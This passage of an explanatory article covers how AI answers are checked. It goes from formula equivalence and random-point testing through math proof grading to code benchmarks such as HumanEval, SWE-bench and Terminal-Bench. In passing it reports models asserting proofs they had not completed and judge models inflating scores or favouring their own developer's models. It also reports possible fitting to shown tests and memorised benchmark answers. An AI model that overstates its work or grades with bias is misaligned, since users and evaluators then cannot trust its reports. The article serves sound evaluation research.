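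The proof turns questions about whole numbers into questions about formulas, using the fact that sin(πn) is zero exactly when n is a whole number. If p is a polynomial in several variables with whole-number coefficients, then the sum of p² and sin²(πn) for each variable n is zero only where every variable is a whole number and p = 0. A general method for deciding whether such sums reach zero would therefore decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can do that. Richardson, writing earlier, used a similar result about equations with exponents, which is why his list includes the exponential function and the logarithm of 2. The absolute value matters because |f| − f is zero for all x exactly when f is never negative, so a test for equality would also determine whether f is ever negative. The full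 proof also has to reduce several variables to one, among other steps.

The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every formula in this class, but a program may still be able to check a particular pair. For polynomials with rational coefficients, an exact method is to expand both and compare the coefficients. The theorem also doesn't cover answers that are plain numbers, with no variable. Mathematicians haven't settled whether a program can always decide if two numbers built from such functions are equal.

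In practice, checkers usually fail for more ordinary reasons. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, list some correct answers that rule-based comparison rejected. One was −4in, where the reference answer was −4ni with an upright i. Another used m instead of n as the counting variable in a product. The researchers attribute the first failure partly to the order of the symbols, but SymPy ignores the order of ordinary factors, so the conversion from LaTeX to a SymPy expression probably caused it. A program that can't establish that two answers are equal must still return a result, and it usually rejects the answer.

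### Testing formulas at random points

A program can compare two polynomials without expanding them by evaluating both at random values of the variables. Equal polynomials agree at every point. If the polynomials aren't equal, their difference D is a nonzero polynomial, and the test wrongly accepts them only at points where D is zero.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often this happens. Let d be the total degree of D, the largest sum of exponents in any term (x²y has total degree 3). If the program picks each variable's value independently and uniformly from a set of s numbers, D is zero with probability at most d/s. For one variable, this follows because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.

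Suppose the reference answer is (x + y)³ and a model answers x³ + y³. The difference is 3xy(x + y), which has degree 3. If the program picks x and y at random from the whole numbers 0 to 9, the chance of a false accept is at most 3/10 by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. The true chance is 19/100, because the difference is zero only for the 19 of 100 pairs in which x or y is 0. With a million values to pick from, the bound falls to 3 in a million, and testing a second independent point lowers it to 9 in a trillion. Freivalds' test for matrix products is the case with degree 1 and two possible values, so its bound is 1/2.

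Evaluating an expression at a point can take far less computation than expanding it. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₃₀ + y₃₀) has more than a billion terms when expanded, but a program can evaluate it at a point with 30 additions and 29 multiplications.

This bound requires exact arithmetic and doesn't extend to all the functions in Richardson's theorem. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so a program that tested only whole numbers would always accept 0 as equivalent, and √(x²) equals x at every positive number but not at negative ones. A checker can still test such formulas at random decimal values that the question allows. If the results differ by much more than rounding error could explain, the formulas are different. If the results agree, the formulas are probably equal, but the chance of a mistake has no general limit.

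### How often rules and judge models make mistakes

Studies of checkers usually report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. False accepts lower precision, while false rejects lower recall.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two answers to each, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision was over 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on a harder dataset. The labels record only whether an answer matches the reference, so these figures don't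 count wrong reference answers as errors.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models solve harder questions, whose answers the rules often fail to recognize. If so, the more models improve, the more rule-based marking understates what they can do.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of the right answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared checkers on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, while a model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. The rule-based checker did worst on answers that were lists or text. Because Gemini had accepted every answer in the sample, the comparison doesn't show how often either checker accepts wrong answers.

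Aggarwal and colleagues compared the two approaches on answers such as equations, sets and matrices. Two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models answered the questions, and Math-Verify and o3, another OpenAI model, each marked the answers. The researchers picked 200 cases where the two verdicts differed, 100 in each direction. Two people from a group of eight then judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer. The 168 cases where the two people agreed became a test set called Principia VerifyBench. On this set, o3 was right in 158 cases and Math-Verify in the other 10.

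That 5.95% is little evidence of Math-Verify's accuracy on ordinary answers, because the sample contained only answers on which the two disagreed and exactly one of them had to be right. The results imply 88 false accepts and 70 false rejects, but the researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so these counts don't show which error is more common in ordinary use. Still, the false accepts show that rule-based checkers can pass wrong answers when the answers are complicated, despite the 99% precision in the earlier study. A likely cause is that a program parses only part of an answer. For instance, Hugging Face's old checker read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as just 0.

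Aggarwal and colleagues mention 13 model-based checkers but report results for nine. These agreed with the human verdicts in 81.5% to 95.2% of cases, and GPT-OSS-120B did best. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reached 92.3% and beat every model trained specifically to check answers. These figures may be somewhat too high, because GPT-OSS-120B had produced some of the answers being checked, and the sample excludes any case where o3 and Math-Verify made the same mistake.

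Judge models also give contradictory verdicts. When Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to sort answers into equivalent groups, it sometimes judged that A equals B and B equals C, but that A doesn't equal C. Comparing numbers exactly can't produce this result, but comparing them within a tolerance can, because two small differences can add up to one that is too large. Huang and colleagues found that many judge models accept some answers with no meaningful content, and that using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent this.

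Combining the two methods makes sense. Huang and colleagues ran Math-Verify first and then had a judge model check only the answers Math-Verify rejected. This raised recall by about three percentage points and kept precision above 98%. But for short numerical answers, where the rules rarely fail, a judge uses more compute and adds a new source of error for little gain.

### Wrong reference answers

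These checks assume that the reference answer is right. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems. Epoch's figure is for problems with errors, which may include faulty questions as well as wrong answers. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on the news aggregator Backlist, the update raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

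Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. A model that solves 5% of the problems loses about half a percentage point, while a model that solves all of them loses 10 points and scores 90%. A score much above 90% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match the key's wrong answers, which it might have memorized.

Some datasets have no human-written answers. For a training set of 248,748 questions, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B answer each question eight times and kept the question if at least five answers agreed. This removes most random slips, but a mistake the model makes consistently becomes the reference answer.

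### Answers that a model can guess

Even when the reference answer is right, a model may match it by luck. Random guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, although a model familiar with past papers could do better by favouring common answers.

Options also help a model that isn't guessing at random, because it can work backwards from them. Aggarwal and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice mathematics and engineering questions, with and without the options. In their results table, o3 scores 69.1% with options and 57.2% without. (Their text gives 62.9% without options, but in the table that is an average over four sources of questions.) Part of the drop is to be expected, since writing out a formula is harder than picking one.

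To make a correct guess unlikely, a question writer can leave out the options, ask for a large or intricate answer, and check that the answer can't be guessed from small cases. For example, a question could ask how many regions a circle is divided into when straight lines join every pair of n points on it and no three lines meet at one point inside. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The obvious guess is that the number doubles each time, which would give the right answer to a question about five points. For 12 points, doubling gives 2,048, but the right answer is 562.

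### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some problems have answers that can be guessed whatever numbers the problem-setter chooses. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for top high-school students, concerns binomial coefficients, the numbers in the rows of Pascal's triangle. The task is to find every positive whole number k such that, for every positive n, the sum of the kth powers of the numbers in row n is divisible by n + 1. The answer is all even numbers. For n = 2 the row is 1, 2, 1, so the sum is 2ᵏ + 2, which is divisible by 3 exactly when k is even. That quick calculation rules out odd k and suggests the answer. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and a program that compared only final answers would give full credit without that proof.

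*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six USAMO problems, with four attempts per problem. Four experienced contestants graded the whole solutions, two to each problem, on the usual scale of 0 to 7 points. The best model, a new version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42. Seven of the 11 averaged 2.0 or less, though leading models at the time matched top human contestants on AIME-style tests. No model averaged more than 0.3 points on Problem 5.

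USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so part of this gap comes from difficulty rather than from bad reasoning behind correct answers. The kinds of mistakes the models made are better evidence of bad reasoning. They often checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, or called a crucial step trivial. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in Problem 5, but put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, which is plausible but hard to establish from one case.

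In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding models for final answers has two general problems: a model can reach the right answer through bad logic or lucky errors, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. They also report that models trained this way often accept invalid proofs with obvious flaws.

Their alternative is a judge model for proofs, trained on experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge could give a bad proof the right score while citing errors that didn't exist, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the errors were real. With help from these judges, their system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the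 system's own grading.

### Grading proofs in 2026

Models now write far better proofs than they did in early 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, compared with 30% for the best model a year earlier. The problems and grading methods differed, but those differences can hardly explain such a large change.

Grading has improved less. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave three judge models a marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem, but the judges still inflated some scores about twentyfold. One judge, o3-mini, gave QwQ 23.8 points where the experts gave 1.2. Another, o4-mini, was closer to the experts' scores but favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer.

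*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., April 2026) tested six newer models on olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%. Results ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that asked for strict step-by-step checking made the models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. When the models misjudged flawed proofs, they characteristically either repeated the faulty argument as if it were valid or filled in a missing step themselves and gave the proof credit for it.

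Naik and colleagues got better results by asking the same model 12 times, with eight different prompts, and accepting a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs that received the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The gain is useful, but many verdicts are still wrong.

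For this reason, the 98% for GPT-5.5 comes from a panel of judge models followed by a manual review of every solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* still calls human grading the most reliable method. In another contest, the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer, the official jury graded an AI's solutions without knowing where they came from, which avoids one source of bias.

A program can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematicians, and most models by default, write proofs in ordinary prose. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes checking such proofs as "extremely labor intensive". Human referees can consider novelty and clarity, and can ask for repairs to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. But as *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, their judgments are subjective, and they must repeat the work for every new system.

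## Running code against unit tests

Code is much easier to check than a written proof, because a computer can run it. Yet until about 2021, researchers mostly scored model-written code by comparing its text with a reference solution. The usual measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference.

Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly, because a tiny change in the text can change what the program does, while programs with very different text can do the same thing. If the reference solution is `return a + b`, the wrong answer `return a - b` matches it more closely than the correct answer `return sum((b, a))`.

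*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with unit tests. The researchers plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's right and wrong solutions to four randomly chosen tasks. The scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Four tasks is a small sample, but two other groups reported similar results that year. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) found little correlation between BLEU and the share of samples that passed the tests, and noted that renaming variables alone can lower a correct program's score. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that BLEU sometimes even fell as accuracy rose.

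All three papers therefore graded programs by running them, which is also how human developers usually judge new code. Text similarity still has a minor role. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which trains several models to write code together, uses a similarity measure called CodeBLEU that also compares the structure of the programs. Almost every program fails early in training, so pass-or-fail results provide little information at that stage, and CodeBLEU helps show whether training is stable. The final measure is still the share of programs that pass hidden tests.

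### One task from prompt to verdict

One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, where the first position is 0. The prompt gives the function's name and a docstring, the short description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. This docstring includes three examples. The model has to write the rest of the function, and Codex did so correctly in a single line. A shorter line that does the same, in which `lst[::2]` picks out the numbers in the even positions, is:

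`return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)`

The grading program then calls the function on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected output. Here are the docstring's three examples used as tests, with a second, faulty function for comparison.

| Input | Expected output | Correct function | `return sum(lst[::2])` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
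| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The faulty function adds every number in an even position without checking whether it is odd. It passes the first two tests because all the numbers in those positions are odd. The third test catches the mistake with an edge case, a list that has no odd numbers in even positions, so the correct sum is zero.

A program normally has to pass every test to count as correct. Partial credit would give the faulty function two thirds of the marks, although it is wrong about most lists. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, the model GPT-Neo passed 10.2% of the tests on average but fully solved only 1.1% of the problems.

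Running unknown code is risky because it might delete files or send data elsewhere, by accident or by design. Chen and colleagues therefore ran Codex's programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Ordinary containers, which package a program with the software it needs, can share resources with the host computer, so the researchers added gVisor, a tool that gives the program an imitation of those resources. They also used firewall rules to block all network connections except those the experiment needed.

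The grader also needs a time limit, because a faulty program may loop forever and, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no program can determine for every other program whether it will finish. The limit can reject a program that would eventually have given the right answer. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex on interview-style problems with a limit of three seconds, it solved 3.7% of them within 1,000 attempts. The figure would have been 7.9% if they had also counted programs that failed no test but ran out of time. Some of those programs may have been wrong, since they were stopped before finishing the slow tests.

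Whether such a rejection is a mistake depends on the specification. Programming contests set time and memory limits as part of the problem. In the contest problem Backspace, for example, a program must determine whether pressing backspace at chosen moments could turn one string into another. The limits are two seconds and 256 megabytes for strings with up to 200,000 characters in total. A program that tries every combination of key presses is wrong by those rules, even if its logic is sound. HumanEval's docstring for the odd-number task, by contrast, contains no speed requirement.

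Some programs behave differently each time they run, for instance because they store a value that affects the next run. A check on such a program isn't deterministic, even if the tests never change. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on their training problems several times to find and remove these cases.

### Deriving pass@k

A model usually writes different code each time, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The standard measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests.

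The simplest way to measure it would be to generate k samples per task and see whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of samples, n, and count how many pass, c. They then work out how often a random choice of k samples from the n would include at least one that passes. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. This gives

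pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

which they average over all the tasks. If fewer than k samples failed, every choice includes a pass, so the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task, 3 of them pass, and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them draw only from the seven that failed. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

If 7 in 10 sampled programs fail, calculating the chance that at least one of five passes as 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, gives too low an answer on average. This calculation treats the five programs as draws with replacement, as if the same failure could come up twice.

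A smaller case shows the bias exactly. Suppose a tester generates two samples, each with a 1/2 chance of passing, so the true pass@2 is 3/4.

| Samples that pass | Probability | Formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **3/4** | **5/8** |

The formula is right on average for any n and k, provided the samples are independent. If each sample passes with probability p, then the samples in any particular set of k all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such sets in which every sample fails, so its average is also (1 − p)ᵏ. The bias of the shortcut shrinks as n grows. With 200 samples, as Chen and colleagues used, and 60 passes, the formula gives 0.836 for k = 5 and the shortcut gives 0.832.

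When k is 1, both methods give c/n, the share of samples that pass. But pass@1 doesn't determine pass@k for larger k. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@10. A model with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

### Who picks the passing sample?

A high pass@100 is useful only if someone can find a working program among the 100 samples. Chen and colleagues say that the measure corresponds to an "oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" choosing the best sample. A programmer using a model to autocomplete a line of code typically has no tests for that line and wants to see one suggestion.

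A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among them, but 44.5% when the choice was the sample with the highest average probability per token according to the model. Most of the gain from extra samples therefore depended on having the tests.

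Sometimes the user does have the tests. Austin and colleagues put each task's tests in the prompt, so a user could run them on every sample and discard the failures. In one of their runs, the largest model produced at least one passing sample out of 80 for 58.4% of the tasks, although only 16.8% of its samples passed. The 58.4% figure fairly describes what a user with those tests could get, at least if the user only wants code that passes them.

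Contests fall in between, because competitors see a few example tests but not the hidden ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure called n@k. The system writes k programs and submits n of them, chosen using only what a human competitor could see. It solves the problem if any submission passes the hidden tests. The paper sets n to 10, partly because contests penalize wrong submissions. Pass@k is the case where all k programs are submitted (k@k), so it is an upper limit on what the system can achieve with k samples.

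### Single functions: HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval has 164 tasks, with an average of 7.7 tests each. The tasks are comparable to easy questions in software job interviews. OpenAI's researchers wrote them by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing website, which already contained solutions to many published problems. For example, there were more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a contest website.

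MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from Austin and colleagues at Google. Crowd workers who knew basic Python wrote 974 short tasks, each with a solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. The researchers ran every solution to confirm that it passed its tests, and made a cleaner set of 426 tasks by correcting or removing ambiguous ones.

MBPP normally shows the model all three tests, so the model could write a program that handles only those inputs, and this happened very occasionally. Showing three tests instead of one helped the largest model solve only three more problems, which suggests that it mostly wasn't using them. Newer models may use the tests more, so this 2021 result may not hold for them. With only three tests, a wrong program can also pass without being written to fit them, which is why later researchers built a stricter set called EvalPlus.

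In 2021 Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's problems with one sample per problem, while GPT-3 solved none. By 2024 HumanEval was too easy to separate the best models. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) argues that HumanEval and MBPP are no longer sufficient for evaluating models. It reports that small models often matched or beat GPT-4 on existing benchmarks, but nearly all of them fell far behind it on newer problems. Several fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval but badly on the new problems, which suggests that their training had fitted them to HumanEval-style tasks.

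Both sets are therefore of little use for ranking leading models in 2026. They can still be useful for ranking small models, or for research on methods, such as Luo and colleagues' work on confidence scores.

### Contest problems: APPS, CodeContests and LiveCodeBench

Contest problems usually require a whole program that reads text and prints an answer. Each hidden test pairs an input with a stored output, so it is a reference-answer check on one input and has the same difficulties of comparison. For example, the Backspace problem asks for YES or NO but accepts any mix of upper and lower case, so a checker that compared the exact text would wrongly reject "Yes".

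Hendrycks and colleagues built the APPS benchmark from 10,000 problems on coding websites, including Codeforces, Kattis and AtCoder. The problems range from counting the vowels in a string to tasks at the level of the International Olympiad in Informatics. APPS has 131,777 tests and 232,421 solutions written by people. Half the problems are for training and half for testing, and the test problems have an average of 21.2 tests each. GPT-Neo scored highest of the four models they tested, at 1.1%.

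Although the average number of tests is large, some problems in the test half have only two. If the only possible answers are YES and NO, an incorrect program can easily pass both. Li and colleagues made CodeContests partly to address this. They collected problems, solutions and tests from Codeforces, added earlier public datasets to the training set, and generated extra tests. They split the data by date, so every training problem is older than every evaluation problem. Their system, AlphaCode, solved 34.2% of the evaluation problems with at most 10 submissions each. In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests, it finished on average slightly below the middle of the field.

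Splitting by date worked for AlphaCode because its developers controlled the training data. But later models may have been trained on both the problems and the solutions in a fixed dataset, so current models' scores on APPS or CodeContests are weak evidence that they can solve new problems.

LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems and labels each with its release date, so testers can count only the problems that appeared after a model's training data ended. The May 2024 edition had 511 problems, with 17 tests each on average. Of the problems, 267 came from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces.

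Comparing scores by problem release date showed signs of memorization that an overall score would have hidden. GPT-4o did much worse on LeetCode problems released after October 2023, when its training data ended, and a DeepSeek model had a similar drop after August 2023. Memorized solutions explain these drops better than harder problems do, because the drops came at different times for different models, close to each model's own training cutoff or release date.

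AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues used them directly. For LeetCode, which doesn't publish its tests, they had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate valid inputs for each problem. For some recent problems they also added inputs on which LeetCode's grader had caught wrong solutions. They left out problems with more than one correct answer, because comparing against a single stored output would reject the other correct answers. Grading those problems requires a goal test, such as one that checks whether a proposed route is valid and short enough.

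At least one strong open model had not saturated LiveCodeBench in early 2026. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 67.2% of version 6 while working through a command line. In the same setup, the model got 93.3% on two years of AIME questions. Stronger models have come out since, so the LiveCodeBench score is weak evidence of how much the best current models can still improve on the benchmark.

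### Repository changes: SWE-bench

Most programming work means changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on this with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, including SymPy, the library that many mathematics checkers use. The model gets the project's whole codebase and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to add and remove.

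The tasks come from pull requests, the changes that developers propose to a project on GitHub. The researchers collected about 93,000 and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had accepted, resolved an issue, and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after the developers' fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also discarded tasks whose tests used a function or class that first appeared in the fix, because a model couldn't guess its name.

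These runs divide the tests into two sets that matter for grading:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that worked.

Suppose an issue describes a function that crashes on an empty list. A patch that made the function return 0 for every list might pass the new fail-to-pass test for empty lists, but it would fail the old tests for ordinary ones. Without the fail-to-pass test, a patch that changed nothing would be accepted.

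To grade a patch, the program restores the old codebase, installs it, adds the developers' new tests, applies the patch and runs the test files. The patch succeeds only if every test in both sets passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. Tests that failed even with the developers' fix don't count.

Tasks have a mean of about 121 tests, but a few very large test files raise that figure. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and only one fail-to-pass test, so the evidence that a patch resolves the issue often comes from a single test. The pass-to-pass tests come only from files that the developers' test changes touched, so a patch could break another part of the project without failing any of them.

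In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when an ordinary search program selected the files for it to read. Formatting was part of the difficulty, because only 43% of its patches could be applied to the code.

Most later results are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks chosen after three people had reviewed each candidate for clear instructions and fair tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes it as mainly a test of small bug fixes. The task reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models have very likely seen the code and many of the fixes in training.

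Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands. Brand and Denain got 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with their scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. Rerunning the tests on the same patch gives the same result, but the percentage measures the model and scaffold together.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of leading models. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* has rated it "Flawed" since September 2026, with faulty tests among the known problems. Researchers can still apply its design, with the same two sets of tests, to newer issues and other projects.

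### Terminal tasks: Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests models on tasks that don't end in a function or a patch, such as compiling a program, configuring a server or training a small neural network. The model types commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, and the benchmark then checks the final state of the machine.

Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, written by hand and reviewed by people. According to Pi and colleagues, each task consists of an instruction in ordinary language, a container with the necessary files and software, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one way to do it. The container gives every attempt the same starting point. The number of tests varies because one task may need only a single correct file, while another needs several programs to work together.

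The tests check the final state, regardless of which commands the model used to reach it. This makes sense when a task has many good solutions, but the tests can miss harm done along the way. For example, they would accept a model that deleted an important file and later restored it. The plan checker VAL, by contrast, examines every step.

A reference solution helps show that a task is possible and that its tests accept at least one right answer. Pi and colleagues also generated a large set of training tasks in the same format, but left out the solutions because reliable ones would have required too much human checking. A language model wrote the tests for these tasks, so some may be impossible to pass. An impossible task does less harm in training, where it wastes an attempt, than in a benchmark, where it lowers every model's score.

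Training on this kind of data raised the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score of a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 3.4% to 27.4%, slightly above GPT-5 Mini's 24.0%. Leading models score much higher. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, with the benchmark's standard scaffold, solved 21 of 36 tasks, or 58.3%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Still, the benchmark wasn't saturated in that setup in June 2026, though better scaffolds or newer models may since have closed much of the gap to a perfect score.

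It is less clear how well Terminal-Bench represents ordinary work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may not mean that a model is good at routine work. The paper offers a competing benchmark, so it has a reason to stress the difference. The criticism is still plausible, because people who write benchmark tasks by hand need an outcome that a script can check, and many everyday terminal jobs, such as finding out why a server is slow, end with an explanation, which a script can't easily check.

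## Wrong programs that pass their tests

A function that takes one 64-bit integer has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all. Some functions are small enough to test completely (two 8-bit numbers give only 65,536 combinations), but the tests for almost any useful program must omit most inputs, and the program may be wrong on any of those.

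Passing a test rules out only the errors that would have shown up on the inputs tested. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none.

### How many random tests are enough?

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of its possible inputs, and a tester picks n inputs independently at random. Each test misses the error with probability 1 − e, so the program passes all n tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

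With e = 0.01 and eight tests, about HumanEval's average, the chance that a wrong program passes is 0.99⁸, or 92%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 tests. For small e, the number of tests needed is close to 3/e, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is about −e.

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Chance that eight random tests miss it | Tests needed to bring that chance to 5% |
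|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 29,956 |

The formula is hard to use in practice because nobody knows e in advance. After n passes, however, a tester can use it to infer that e is probably below 3/n. This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

A program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. It gets three years wrong in every 400, so the error rate e is 0.0075, and a test of eight random years would miss the mistake 94% of the time. If the tester draws only from the years 1901 to 2099, e is zero and no number of tests will reveal the mistake, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which is a leap year.

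A tester who knows the calendar would try 1900. That input always catches the error, while 398 random years from the full cycle would have a 95% chance of catching it. Good testers try inputs that often break programs, such as zero, an empty list, repeated items, or the values on either side of a limit. A function that fails only when its 64-bit input is zero would almost never fail a random test, but zero is one of the first inputs most people would try.

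Tests catch a bug only if someone thinks of inputs that trigger it. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 position paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, mainly from Stanford University, gives the example of Java's standard binary search, which found the midpoint between two positions in a list by adding them and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could exceed the limit of Java's ordinary integers and become negative. The bug survived for nearly a decade because nobody tested it with lists that long.

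### How many accepted programs are wrong?

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) used manual inspection to count wrong programs that had passed their tests. For each dataset, it took 50 random problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved according to the tests, and examined one accepted program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
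|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The final version of CodeContests has extra tests, which the developers made by slightly changing existing inputs, for instance by adding to a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer.

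This was a big improvement, but 4% is only two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Slow programs remained a problem. The new tests were better at catching bad logic than inefficiency, probably because small changes rarely make an input much longer.

The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on how many of the programs were right to begin with, as with GPT-4's judgments of Game of 24 answers, so the table's 30% figure for HumanEval doesn't apply to all programs that pass its tests. If tests accept every right program and 5% of wrong ones, 83% of the accepted programs are wrong when a model gets 1% of its programs right, but only 1.2% are wrong when a model gets 80% right. AlphaCode's developers used a small model and up to a million attempts per problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass.

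For stronger models, the best-known evidence comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, who built a tool called EvalPlus to add tests to existing benchmarks. They applied it to HumanEval as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and proposes about 30 new inputs per task.
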